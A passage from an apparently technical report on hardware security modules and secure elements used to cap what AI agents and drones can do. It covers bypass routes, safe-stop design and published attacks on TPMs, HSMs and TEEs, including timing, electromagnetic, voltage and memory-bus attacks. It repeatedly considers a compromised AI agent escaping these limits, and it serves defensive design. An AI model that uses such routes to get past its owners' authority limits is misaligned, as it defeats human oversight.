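There are still ways around the chip. Hardware wallets usually give the owner a recovery phrase, a list of words from which anyone can rebuild the key, so an agent that finds a photograph of the list no longer needs the chip. The owner of a digital token can also sign a standing approval, which lets another program withdraw up to a set amount later. A device that counts signatures counts the approval as one, however many withdrawals follow.

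The drone's gate is complete if the motor controller won't start the rotors without a tag. Drone control boards often accept commands from several sources, such as the host, a telemetry radio, a hand-held remote control and a USB port. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) describes MAVLink, a common protocol for such commands, as having no encryption or authentication, but the protocol's second version does allow signed messages, though it doesn't require them. The controller should therefore check the tag in the code that switches on the motors, after all the inputs have come together. It must also reject new firmware from the host unless a party other than the host has signed it, or an intruder could install a version without the check.

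Suppose the utility keeps its inspection photographs in cloud storage. An agent tidies the archive, and an HSM signs at most 100 of the agent's deletion requests a day. The storage service also accepts an administrator's access key, which someone pasted into a backup script. If the agent reads the script, it can use the key to delete the whole archive, and the HSM won't count any of those deletions.

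When *k* separate routes lead to the same action, their limits add up:

*N*<sub>total</sub> = *N*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>2</sub> + … + *N<sub>k</sub>*

A better HSM would not cap the total number of deletions while any one route remains unlimited. The utility has to cancel the administrator's key or make it read-only. It also has to check whether the service exchanges a signed login for a session token. If it does, the HSM counts only logins, and the agent can delete any number of photographs until the token expires.

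| Gate | Where the check runs | Routes around the device | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment network | Other people's computers | Recovery phrase, standing approvals | For direct transfers, if no copy of the key exists |
| Motor controller | Beside the motors | Other ports, new firmware, rewiring | If every input passes the tag check; rewiring needs physical access |
| Cloud service | The provider's servers | Administrator's key, session tokens | Only once the service refuses other credentials |

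The utility can easily test its drone by unplugging the secure element and trying every input it knows of. If the rotors turn, commands can reach them without going through the secure element. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) checks signed missions before they reach a robot's controller and assumes that no attacker can send the controller commands that bypass this check. If a drone has a USB port, the builder has to make sure that attackers can't use it to send such commands.

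### From the planner to the rotors

At 11:24 the drone has 23 flights left, and its planner decides to inspect tower 311. The command then takes this path.

1. The planner calls the host's take-off function. The host fetches a nonce, *n*, from the motor controller and passes it to the secure element.
2. After its usual checks, the secure element lowers the allowance to 22 and returns the tag *t* = MAC(*K*, "take-off" ‖ *n*).
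3. The motor controller verifies *t*, deletes *n* and starts the rotors.
4. For the next 60 seconds the motor controller accepts steering commands from the host without tags.
5. Before the minute is over, the host obtains another tag over a new nonce, this time with the label "continue". The secure element checks the lease again but leaves the allowance at 22.

Without the labels, the host could request a "continue" tag, which costs no flight, and use it to take off.

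The tags limit how often the drone flies and how long it stays up, but a compromised host can steer it anywhere while the lease lasts. To keep the drone away from a village, the motor controller would need its own position sensor and map.

### Signing times and control loops

Steering commands carry no tags because a secure element is too slow to approve each one. A typical autopilot for a small drone adjusts the motors about 400 times a second, or every 2.5 milliseconds. Junaid (2026), in *Zirah*, timed two signatures on an ATECC608, a cheap secure element, at 94.6 and 130.4 milliseconds. The autopilot would adjust the motors about 38 times during the faster one. Other secure elements take about 50 to 300 milliseconds, and Intel's firmware TPM averaged 130 milliseconds in *TPM-FAIL* (2019). The radio link adds comparatively little delay, typically 2 to 5 milliseconds between a ground station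 and a drone, according to *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025).

ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, adds the problem of variable signing time, because the signer discards candidate signatures until one meets the standard's conditions. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026), one in a hundred signatures on a small microcontroller took 584 milliseconds or more, and the slowest of 10,000 took 1,157 milliseconds. A control loop with a 100-millisecond deadline would miss it if it had to wait for one of these slow signatures, even if most signatures finish sooner.

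Designers therefore use a signature to open a session and MACs for the messages within it. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) does this for status reports from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that run industrial machinery. At the start of a session, the PLC and a supervising computer agree on a secret key, and the supervising computer signs a record of the session's number, expiry and other terms. The PLC then attaches a MAC to each report.

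Adding one MAC per control cycle raised the median execution time from 0.13 to 5.4 microseconds, and the deadline was 10 milliseconds. The PLC missed no deadlines in 210,000 cycles across seven test configurations. Das and colleagues also kept slow TPM writes out of the control loop by reserving report numbers in blocks of 64, with each reservation taking 15.8 milliseconds. They did not test motor commands, but a MAC over a command of similar length should take about as long.

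The speed depends on where the session key is kept. In these tests, a Raspberry Pi computed the MACs on its main processor. If the drone's host held the session key, an intruder could authenticate any command until the session ended. Keeping the key in a secure element prevents this but is much slower, because a typical secure element takes 12 to 75 milliseconds to hash even 32 bytes, including the slow link to the host. That delay is acceptable for the drone, which needs only one tag a minute, but a machine that needs a protected check on every command needs a security processor on the same chip as its main processor.

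### How vehicles place the HSM

Cars have such processors. A modern car contains many electronic control units, small computers for functions such as braking and steering. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) reviews three ways of building an HSM into a control unit's main chip.

| Placement | Separation from the main processor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated coprocessor | Own processor core and memory | Larger, more expensive chip |
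| Security island | Fenced-off part of the chip that may share memory or cryptographic circuits | A configuration error can open the fence |
| Firmware on a general-purpose core | Privileged mode and memory protection | Weakest isolation, most exposed to software flaws |

They consider TPMs a poor fit for hard real-time work because of their delays and command interface. Manthe adds in *Trusted Execution Environments in Automotive Real-Time Systems* that a separate TPM communicates over an external bus, which is easier to attack than a connection inside the chip. He also describes three standard classes of automotive HSM, all of which have hardware for symmetric cryptography, but only the largest has hardware for signatures. This suits the session pattern, whose frequent operations are symmetric.

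A car's HSM is often only part of a gate. It answers requests from the main processor, which then acts on the answer. Medam and Bruce therefore consider the interface between the two as important as the cryptography, because software that can bypass or fake the HSM's answer defeats the check. MACs on messages between control units help. A gadget plugged into the car's wiring can't operate the brakes if the brake unit rejects messages without a valid MAC. But an intruder who controls the main processor of a unit authorized to send brake commands can obtain a MAC for a false command unless the HSM also checks the command.

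Integration also fails in more ordinary ways. Medam and Bruce list debug ports left open in production, badly configured access rules and signing keys reused across product lines. HSMs from different suppliers also store keys differently and have different interfaces, which the carmaker has to reconcile.

Real-time work requires a guaranteed maximum delay, not just a low average. Designers meet this requirement with simple interfaces, dedicated circuits and asynchronous requests, which let the main processor continue while the HSM works. Asynchronous requests suit a software update but not a gate, which must block the action until the HSM responds. An urgent action such as braking must therefore be authorized in advance.

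Vehicles also stay in use for 10 to 20 years, while some of the start-up code and root keys in the HSM can never change. Newer signature schemes may need larger keys than the chip can store. Junaid's secure element could not hold the ML-DSA key, so the key was kept in the ordinary memory of the microcontroller beside it. Manthe doubts that current automotive security hardware can run quantum-resistant algorithms and proposes a software-only security module running on one of the main processor's fast cores. This module would be easier to update but would lose the HSM's random number generator, and its isolation would depend on correct memory settings at start-up.

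Medam and Bruce rate firmware-based isolation as the weakest, and neither publication reports measurements that would settle the matter. A fixed chip seems the better choice for the drone's take-off tags. Quantum computers threaten signatures much more than MACs, so the tags can stay as they are while the utility plans to replace the signature scheme for its grants.

### When refusing is dangerous

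If a payment device rejects a transaction it cannot verify, the money stays where it is. Similarly, a drone stays safely on the ground if its secure element blocks take-off. But if a controller cut the motors at a height of 60 metres, the aircraft would fall for √(2 × 60 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 3.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and hit the ground at about 120 km/h.

The drone therefore needs reserved authority, a permission set aside in advance for reaching a safe state and usable for nothing else. It could work like this:

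- Each take-off tag includes permission for one landing. The host, the secure element and the radio may all have failed by the time the drone has to land, so landing requires no further message.
- When a "continue" tag fails to arrive, the motor controller flies the landing itself and ignores the host. If the planner were still steering, it could call any route a landing.
- The motor controller picks the destination from a list of sites that the control centre signed that morning, and the payload release stays locked.
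- The motor controller starts the landing early if the battery falls to the charge that the landing needs. Otherwise the planner could use up the reserve by flying until the battery was nearly empty.
- Once the drone is down, the rotors stay locked until a new take-off tag arrives, which costs a flight.

Suppose the nearest landing site is never more than five minutes away, including the descent. With the slow timer considered earlier, a ten-minute lease ends at most 14.8 minutes after the control centre's last signature. The last "continue" tag can add another minute, and the landing can add five more. The drone is on the ground within about 21 minutes of that signature, if the motor controller's own timer is accurate.

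A gate that compares two tags needs little code, but one that can land an aircraft needs flight software, a position sensor and a map, all of which must be correct. An attacker at level 3 can also falsify the satellite position. A slow vertical descent avoids that problem but may end on a road or on the power line.

A software agent can need a reserve too. Suppose an agent has hired a crane for Thursday, but the agent's authority ends on Wednesday. If it can no longer send any requests, the utility pays for a crane that nobody uses. The utility could avoid this cost by reserving a permission that lets the agent cancel existing bookings but not make new ones. Cancelling can also do harm, so the utility would have to list which bookings the permission covers.

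### Emergency stops and safety controllers

Factories dealt with this problem before their machines were networked. In the classic emergency-stop circuit, a loop of wire keeps the motor's power switched on. Pressing the button opens the loop and cuts the power without any software, and a broken wire does the same. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. Category 1 suits heavy rollers that need powered brakes, and the drone's landing resembles it.

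An emergency-stop button needs no password because the person pressing it has to stand beside the machine. A stop command by radio can be sent from a distance, so it needs a signature. As a result, a passer-by without the signing key can't stop a drone they see heading for a crane.

Chemical plants go further and install an independent safety controller with its own sensors and valves. If the pressure passes a limit, this controller shuts the process down regardless of what the ordinary control computer commands. The drone's motor controller does the same when it ignores the host's commands and lands the drone.

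Safety engineers have designed these controllers mainly to handle faults, which behave differently from attackers. In 2017 intruders installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the programming position. The intruders apparently made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Being independent of the control computer gave the safety controllers little protection once the intruders could reprogram the safety controllers directly.

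Safety and authority also need separate checks. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot that must deliver medicine to Station 101. A printed notice directs it to Station 103 instead. The new route is physically safe, so a safety check alone would accept it, even though nobody with authority changed the destination. In their design, an action must pass both an authorisation gate and a safety gate. They have tried the authorisation gate on plans from two language models, but not yet in a simulator or on a robot.

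Requiring both approvals makes sense for the planner's actions but would be a mistake for the emergency landing, because an expired grant would then block the only manoeuvre the drone still has to make.

### An attacker who wants the system to stop

Attackers can exploit any safe stop by triggering it deliberately. For example, someone with a radio jammer can block the drone's lease renewals and force it to land within about ten minutes. A longer lease would keep the drone flying longer under jamming, but if the jammer also blocked a revocation, the drone would take that much longer to stop. For inspection flights a short lease is usually better, since an unnecessary landing does little harm. The owner of a ventilator should provide a second communication link or a local operator before shortening its lease.

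An attacker doesn't need a jammer to give a robot a false warning. Chepuri and Srivastava include attacks in which a sign or spoken message tells the robot to stop, wait or return to base. Their gate prevents such a message from changing the mission, but it can't make a deceived planner carry the mission out. If the planner follows the sign and proposes no action, the robot stands still without breaking any rule. The control centre can notice that the robot has made no progress and send someone to check.

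Overload can stop a system even without an attacker. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), up to 20 agents shared one physical TPM, which handled their signing requests one at a time. With all 20 active, a request took up to 178.7 seconds. Each agent's session lasted 300 seconds, less than two such waits. Of the 68 errors in the tests, 67 came from expired sessions or used-up quotas. The system had no way to renew a session or slow the incoming requests.

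The same could happen at the utility's control centre. If an intruder on one drone flooded the HSM with renewal requests, the other nine drones might lose their leases and land. A limit on requests per drone would confine the damage to the compromised one. The HSM also needs capacity reserved for urgent requests such as revocations, so that they don't wait behind thousands of renewals.

A thief who knows the approved landing sites can also jam the radio to force the drone to land where someone is waiting to take it. The utility can choose sites behind locked fences, but there may be none along a remote power line, and the secure element then has to withstand whatever tools the thief has.

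## How hardware security devices have been broken

A thief who forces the drone to land can keep its secure element for months and attack it with any tools he can afford. An AI agent that has taken over the drone's host has no physical access to the chip but can send it commands continuously. Researchers have broken commercial devices with both kinds of access. Their attacks target five kinds of weak point: the commands a device accepts, bugs in its firmware, physical signals that reveal its secrets, its enclosure and wiring, and the people who supply and run it.

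### Commands with unintended effects

Some devices reveal a secret, or attest to something false, in response to commands they are supposed to accept. The classic example is the export-and-decrypt sequence that an HSM blocks by making a key unextractable. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues used a program to search for such sequences. Of the 17 commercial tokens they tested, nine revealed sensitive keys, and the other eight had severely restricted functions. The attacks required only a computer connected to the token.

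A flaw disclosed in August 2026 undermined attestation instead. The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code for TPM 2.0, which many manufacturers use in their own TPMs. Its *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) explains that the code reused memory without erasing the old contents, so a TPM could certify a key it did not hold. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could obtain a certificate for a false key and then sign attestation reports with it. The utility's control centre would accept those reports as proof that the drone's host was running approved software, and would sign the morning's grant. The secure element would still stop the drone after 40 flights, because it doesn't rely on the host's TPM.

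The flaw was in every revision of the code up to 2025. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists 37 organisations. A day after publication, it listed AMD and Intel as affected, four organisations as unaffected and the other 31 as unknown. One of the four was libtpms, a software TPM whose maintainer had already fixed the flaw in his copy of the code while correcting another one catalogued in 2021. AMD had released corrected firmware for most of its processors by May, according to TechSpot. Until a TPM receives the fix, services that certify TPM keys can protect themselves by checking the TPM's reply for a detail that reveals a false key.

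### Bugs in the firmware

Researchers at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, examined an HSM on a card inside an ordinary server. They assumed that the attacker controlled the server but had no password for the HSM. Their paper, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), reports 14 vulnerabilities found with a fuzzer, a program that sends a device large numbers of randomly altered messages. One flaw let them run their own code inside the HSM without logging in. They could then copy every key, make new keys predictable and install a backdoor that survived firmware updates.

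The manufacturer fixed the flaws. Ledger didn't name the manufacturer, but Surdhar (2019), writing for a competitor in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, said Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger. The abstract of the researchers' talk, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules*, describes a vendor whose products are common in major banks and large cloud companies.

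If the utility's signing server had contained this HSM, the intruder who lost access at noon could have taken the key itself. The HSM's main process ran with full administrator rights on a Linux kernel from 2009, so a single error exposed everything. The device also accepted customers' own programs. Ledger's researchers used this feature to study the HSM from the inside, and an attacker could use it to install a malicious program. The utility's HSM needs the same feature to reject grants for more than 40 flights, even though it gives an intruder more to attack.

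AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, were the first with the SEV-SNP form of TEE. A small security processor inside each chip signs its attestation reports. AMD designed the signing key so that old firmware could not pass itself off as new. The chip starts from a secret root seed, *s*<sub>255</sub>, and repeatedly computes

*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> = Hash(*s<sub>i</sub>*)

Firmware with security version *i* receives a key derived from *s<sub>i</sub>*. Nobody can reverse the hash, so version 10 can compute the seeds for version 9 and below but not for version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore can't sign as new firmware unless they obtain *s*<sub>255</sub>.

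Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this root seed using software alone. In 2021, AMD had disclosed, without technical details, a flaw in start-up code that it can't change after manufacture. Shen and Qin used this flaw to run their own code on the security processor, where they found that the chip restricted reading the fuses that hold the seed but not writing to them. An attacker who has full control of the server and can replace the firmware in its flash memory can use this attack to forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version.

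AMD published a bulletin about the first part of the attack in May 2026. It replied that the second part required no action, because the attacker first had to exploit a known flaw. This reply is unconvincing, since versioned keys were meant to keep flaws in old firmware from harming users of new firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors. A customer that relies on attestation should probably stop accepting reports from those processors.

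An earlier bug in the TPM reference code required even less access. According to AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, a program without administrator rights could trigger it and might then read data stored in the TPM or make the TPM unavailable. An agent at attacker level 1 can run such a program.

### Side channels

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, such as its duration or the radiation it gives off, that depends on a secret. The attacks in *TPM-FAIL* used the time that TPMs took to produce signatures with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. For each message *m*, the device chooses a new secret number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and then calculates

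*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*H*(*m*) + *dr*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the equation for *d*. The TPMs finished slightly sooner when *k* began with zeros. Each fast signature therefore revealed a few bits of *k*, and an established mathematical technique could combine these fragments into the key.

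On Intel's firmware TPM, 78 signatures whose *k* began with four zero bits were usually enough to recover the key. About one *k* in 16 begins this way, so the attacker needed roughly 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures, which took four minutes to collect with administrator rights. An ordinary user needed about 15,000 signatures and 18 minutes because the timings were less precise. A remote client of a VPN server needed about 44,000 signatures and five hours. The researchers also recovered a key from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics after 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes.

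Intel released corrected firmware in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics produced a new version that withstood the researchers' attack. Limiting the number of signatures per day also slows such attacks. With a limit of 1,500, an attacker could still collect 1,248 signatures within a day, but collecting 40,000 would take almost four weeks. The 2026 disclosures about the TPM reference code included another timing leak, in decryption. Trusted Computing Group says a local attacker with elevated privileges could feasibly exploit it.

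In the 2024 EUCLEAK attack, a researcher at NinjaLab recorded the electromagnetic signals of an Infineon secure element while it signed, and recovered the private key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in. An attacker needs only a few minutes of recordings but has to get a probe close to the chip. The equipment costs €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*.

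With the private key, an attacker can make a working copy of the device. Infineon had tested a fix by July 2024, according to SC Media. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) reports that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. The owner of an older YubiKey can't update its firmware and has to replace it. GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, as affected.

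The drone's secure element holds no private signing key that this attack could extract, because it checks grants with a public key and protects take-off tags with a MAC. The safety officer's smart card does hold a private signing key. If the card contained an affected chip, someone who borrowed it for an afternoon could extract the key and approve payload releases long after returning the card.

### Physical intrusion

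In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) attacked the firmware TPM in AMD processors. Using equipment costing about $195, they briefly disturbed the supply voltage of the processor's security core, which then accepted software that AMD had not signed. They could obtain a secret unique to a laptop's processor with two to three hours of physical access to the laptop.

That secret lets an attacker read and change everything the firmware TPM has saved on the motherboard's flash chip, including any monotonic counter. The attacker can also get around the TPM's limit on PIN guesses by testing them on another computer. After the first visit, the attacker needs access only to the flash chip. If the host's software can write to that chip, an accomplice who spent an afternoon with the machine could give an agent lasting control of the TPM's stored state.

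AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* rates the attack's severity as high. Cybersecurity Help's database entry, *fTPM voltage fault injection attack in AMD processors* (2023), listed no patch that August. A separate TPM chip would avoid this attack, but researchers have tapped the motherboard wires that carry such a chip's messages to the processor.

Cloud TEEs have a similar weakness between the processor and its main memory. Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5, according to Intel (2025). The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the TEE.fail equipment at under $1,000.

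*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design decision. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

*C* = Enc(*K*, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who records the traffic can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out secret keys. An attacker who can also write to memory can roll back a value without a restart, unless the processor has separate protection against replay. Suppose a TEE keeps an agent's allowance at a fixed address, and the allowance is 40 at 08:00. If the attacker copies the ciphertext then and puts it back at noon, it decrypts to 40 again.

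TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. They included attestation keys, which an attacker can also use against Nvidia's confidential computing on graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can forge proof that a program is running in a genuine TEE when it is running on an unprotected machine. A customer that accepts reports from any genuine chip can therefore be deceived with a key from a single opened server anywhere in the world. Accepting reports only from a list of known machines reduces this risk.

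AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on scope. A robust hardware fix would require a new encryption circuit inside the processor. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its ciphertext changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix. Manufacturers can reasonably define what their products protect against, but an owner who rents a TEE because they distrust the cloud provider needs protection from that provider's technicians, who can open the server.

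### Tamper response

In a typical HSM, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the circuit board, and a battery-powered circuit erases the master key if someone opens the device and breaks a wire. Temperature and voltage sensors can also trigger erasure, because very cold memory keeps its contents for a while without power and an abnormal voltage can make a processor skip a check. Erasing the 32-byte master key is enough, since it encrypts all the other keys.

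This response depends on power. An HSM whose battery runs out usually loses its keys, which is inconvenient but safe. Most secure elements have no battery, so their sensors work only while the host supplies power. A thief can examine the unpowered chip without triggering the sensors. The drone's secure element has a battery for its timer, and the designer could also use that battery to monitor a mesh.

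An attacker can also trigger the tamper response on purpose to destroy the keys. The utility then has to restore them from a backup, so the backup needs as much protection as the HSM. No tamper sensor would have reacted to Ledger's attack, because nobody opened the case.

### Suppliers and insiders

The Milan start-up flaw also creates a supply-chain risk. Someone who handles a server before delivery could add code to its firmware, and the machine would still start normally. Customers who use SEV-SNP can check the firmware version through attestation, if nobody has stolen the root seed. Shen and Qin point out that AMD's Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flawed start-up code but lack that check. AMD recommends protecting the flash memory, which an owner can do by reinstalling official firmware when the machine arrives.

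A supplier can lose its customers' secrets without anyone touching their devices. In 2011, intruders broke into the network of RSA, which made the SecurID login tokens that many companies used, and stole information. RSA later confirmed that intruders had used this information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. It offered to replace customers' tokens, although they still worked as designed. The drone's secure element would have the same weakness if its maker kept copies of the keys it installed, so the utility should have each chip generate its own keys.

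### Which attacks need only software

The table below sorts the main attacks by the lowest attacker level at which they worked. The times cover only the attack itself, not the months of research behind it.

| Lowest level | Case | Access and equipment | Time | What the attacker gains | Software alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the host | *TPM-FAIL*, Intel firmware TPM | Client connection to a VPN server | About 5 hours | A signing key | Yes |
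| 1 | *TPM-FAIL*, same TPM | Ordinary user account | 18 minutes | A signing key | Yes |
| 1 | TPM memory-reading bug | Ordinary program | Not reported | Possibly data stored in the TPM | Yes |
| 2 | *TPM-FAIL*, STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator rights | 80 minutes | A signing key | Yes |
| 2 | TPM reference code, 2026 | Administrator rights | Not reported | False attestation reports | Yes |
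| 2 | HSM card, 2019 | Control of the server, no HSM password | Not reported | Every key and a lasting backdoor | Yes |
| 2 | AMD Milan, 2026 | Control of the server and its firmware | Not reported | The root seed and false attestation reports | Yes |
| 4 | AMD firmware TPM, 2023 | Opened computer, about $195 | 2 to 3 hours | The TPM's entire stored state | No |
| 4 | EUCLEAK, 2024 | Probe beside the chip, about €11,000 | A few minutes of recording | A signing key | No |
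| 4 | TEE.fail, 2025 | Opened server, under $1,000 | Not reported | Attestation keys and other secrets | No |
| 5 | RSA, 2011 | Intrusion into the supplier's network | Not published | Information about customers' tokens | Yes, at the supplier |

A misbehaving agent could therefore have carried out most of these attacks without a human accomplice. It wouldn't always have to devise the attack itself, since some source code is public, including Shen and Qin's. Manufacturers have fixed most of the flaws in the first six rows, so the immediate danger is to machines whose owners haven't installed the updates. The RSA case also shows that an attacker can reach level 5 over a network if the supplier keeps secrets on ordinary computers.

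Ledger's attack required control of the server that contained the HSM, so an agent that runs on another machine and can only submit grants in a fixed format would have to break into that server before it could send the HSM a malformed command. The drone's host and secure element, however, are in the same aircraft, so the secure element has to withstand anything the host sends it.

### What a certificate covers

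A FIPS 140-3 certificate means that an accredited laboratory has tested one version of a cryptographic module against a fixed list of requirements at one of four security levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Who can use the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; software can qualify | No login required |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering | Login by role, such as operator |
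| 3 | Strong enclosure; erases keys when someone opens a cover or door | Login by individual identity |
| 4 | Detects penetration from any direction and erases keys; protects against induced faults | Login with more than one factor |

Under NIST's transition schedule, certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, could remain active through 21 September 2026. Any still active after that date were to move to a historical list. Federal agencies may keep modules on that list in existing systems after assessing the risk, but should not choose them for new systems. A module's security does not change when its certificate moves to the list.

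Common Criteria is an international scheme in which the manufacturer states what a product protects and against which threats, often using a standard profile for that type of product. A laboratory then studies the design and tries to defeat the product's protections. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, measures how thorough the examination was. An EAL 5 product isn't necessarily harder to break than an EAL 4 one, because their manufacturers may claim protection against different attacks.

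The STMicroelectronics chip in *TPM-FAIL* was certified under both FIPS 140-2 (Level 2) and Common Criteria (EAL 4+). Its Common Criteria profile required resistance to timing attacks, so the evaluation had missed a flaw within its scope. The researchers counted this as Common Criteria's second failure with TPMs. The first was ROCA, in which certified Infineon chips generated keys so weak that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone. The error behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the highest-level Common Criteria evaluations, according to Candid.Technology.

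FIPS 140-3 gives even less assurance about side channels. The standard mentions them, but NIST had set no pass/fail criteria for them when laboratories began using it. Under both schemes, a certificate covers only one version of the firmware, so an owner may have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware that is not yet certified.

Neither certificate covers the system around the device. A laboratory does not check whether the utility's own grant-checking program inside the HSM is correct, whether the flight count is on an unprotected server, whether the motors can start without a tag, or whether one administrator can reissue all the key holders' cards. A certificate is useful evidence that a chip resists known attacks, but the owner still has to test the rest of the system.

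### Closed firmware and small interfaces

Most buyers can't inspect an HSM's firmware, and few outsiders have tried. Ledger found almost no independent information about HSM security, and attributes the lack of outside research to the devices' high price and secure locations. Secrecy also delayed the discovery of EUCLEAK, a vulnerability in Infineon's closed code. NinjaLab worked out how that code produced signatures only after finding a similar chip in a card that accepted outside programs.

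Critics of closed firmware argue that secrecy gives less protection as AI systems get better at finding flaws. Ledger's basic fuzzer, which used no AI, found flaws that the manufacturer had missed. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 real ones. Those systems had the source code, whereas an attacker on closed firmware first has to obtain a copy and work out what it does. This took Shen and Qin extensive effort, but AI systems can help with that work too.

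An agent on the host also has a working device to experiment on. Some of Ledger's malformed messages crashed the host's driver or exhausted the HSM's memory, so a careless search for flaws would probably attract attention. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, which may give them an advantage with new products. This helps much less with the millions of devices already in use, because owners install updates late and nobody can correct start-up code fixed in the chip.

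Supporters of small, fixed interfaces reply that a device with few functions can be formally verified, meaning that a computer checks a proof that the program behaves correctly for every possible input. The drone's secure element needs perhaps six commands: accept a grant, renew the lease, issue a tag, raise the epoch, replace a key and report its state. Its designers could prove that it never issues more take-off tags under one grant than the allowance permits. The proofs for Memoir and the seL4 kernel show that software of this size can be verified. An attacker's AI, however capable, can't find an input that breaks a correctly proven property, as long as the device behaves as the proof assumes.

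Some attacks make that assumption false. Disturbing the voltage of AMD's security core made the hardware depart from its program, so a proof about the program would not have helped. The Infineon chips leaked the key while producing correct signatures, so a proof that their output was correct would not have revealed the leak. Designers can separately prove that a program's running time doesn't depend on its secrets, but that proof doesn't rule out leaks through electromagnetic radiation or power use. The TPM 2.0 interface has more than a hundred commands, which makes it much harder to verify than the drone's six-command interface.

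If the attacker is limited to software, the case for small interfaces is the stronger one, because verification addresses the command flaws and firmware bugs behind most of the software-only attacks in the table. But buyers can rarely find devices with small, verified interfaces, and the criticism of closed firmware applies to the general-purpose HSMs they use instead. The utility can get part of the benefit by keeping the flight count in a secure element that runs one small program and refuses to load others. It should also give every drone its own MAC key, so a thief who breaks one chip can make take-off tags for only one drone.

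## Designs for AI agents and robots, and how far they have been tested

The drone's six-command secure element is hypothetical. The nearest published design for software agents has five commands, but nobody has built it.

### Agent authority in TPM registers

*BLADE-AGENT-HSM*, which Burak Oktenli of Georgetown University released in May 2026, is a reference design, a plan for others to build from. It ties five facts about an AI agent to the boot registers of a TPM:

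- the authority tier, which is the agent's current level;
- the audit ledger, a record of what the agent has done;
- the tool policy, which lists the tools it may call;
- the spawn quorum, presumably the approvals it needs before it can start further agents;
- the tamper state, which records whether the device has detected interference.

The host can reach the device only through the five commands.

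To see what the registers contribute, suppose a signing key works only while a register has the value for tier 2. With *H* for SHA-256 and *R*<sub>0</sub> for the register's starting value of zero, the device computes

*R*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *H*("tier 2"))

If the owner lowers the agent to tier 1, the device extends the register again:

*R*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*R*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *H*("tier 1"))

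The key stops working. An intruder with full control of the host can extend the register further but can't find an input that turns *R*<sub>2</sub> back into *R*<sub>1</sub>, so the agent stays demoted while the machine is on. A restart sets the register back to zero. If the intruder can then supply "tier 2" as the first input, the register returns to *R*<sub>1</sub> and the key works again. Registers alone therefore don't prevent rollback, and a builder would have to add a counter in the TPM's permanent memory. The builder would also have to avoid the two of a PC's 24 registers that ordinary software can reset at any time.

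A register also holds a digest, so a TPM can check whether the register equals a certain value but not whether the agent has made fewer than 40 calls. The five facts don't include a remaining allowance or an expiry date, so an owner who wanted to allow "40 uses within 24 hours" would have to add conditions on a counter and a clock.

The design works with AUTHREX-AGENT, a thin layer of software on the agent's side. If that layer is what blocks forbidden tool calls, an intruder at level 2 can remove it and call the tools directly. The gate would be much stronger if the services behind the tools refused any request without a signature from the device.

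Oktenli has tested the logic in an emulator that runs in a web browser. It includes repeatable tests and reference traces, so anyone can check that the rules produce the same decisions. Oktenli also compares a software-only version with one backed by an emulated HSM. Because the emulated HSM is itself a program, the comparison can show what would follow if the hardware kept its state safe, but not whether real hardware would do so. Oktenli does not claim to have finished hardware, tests with hardware in the loop, side-channel measurements or certification.

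### Authority levels for a rover

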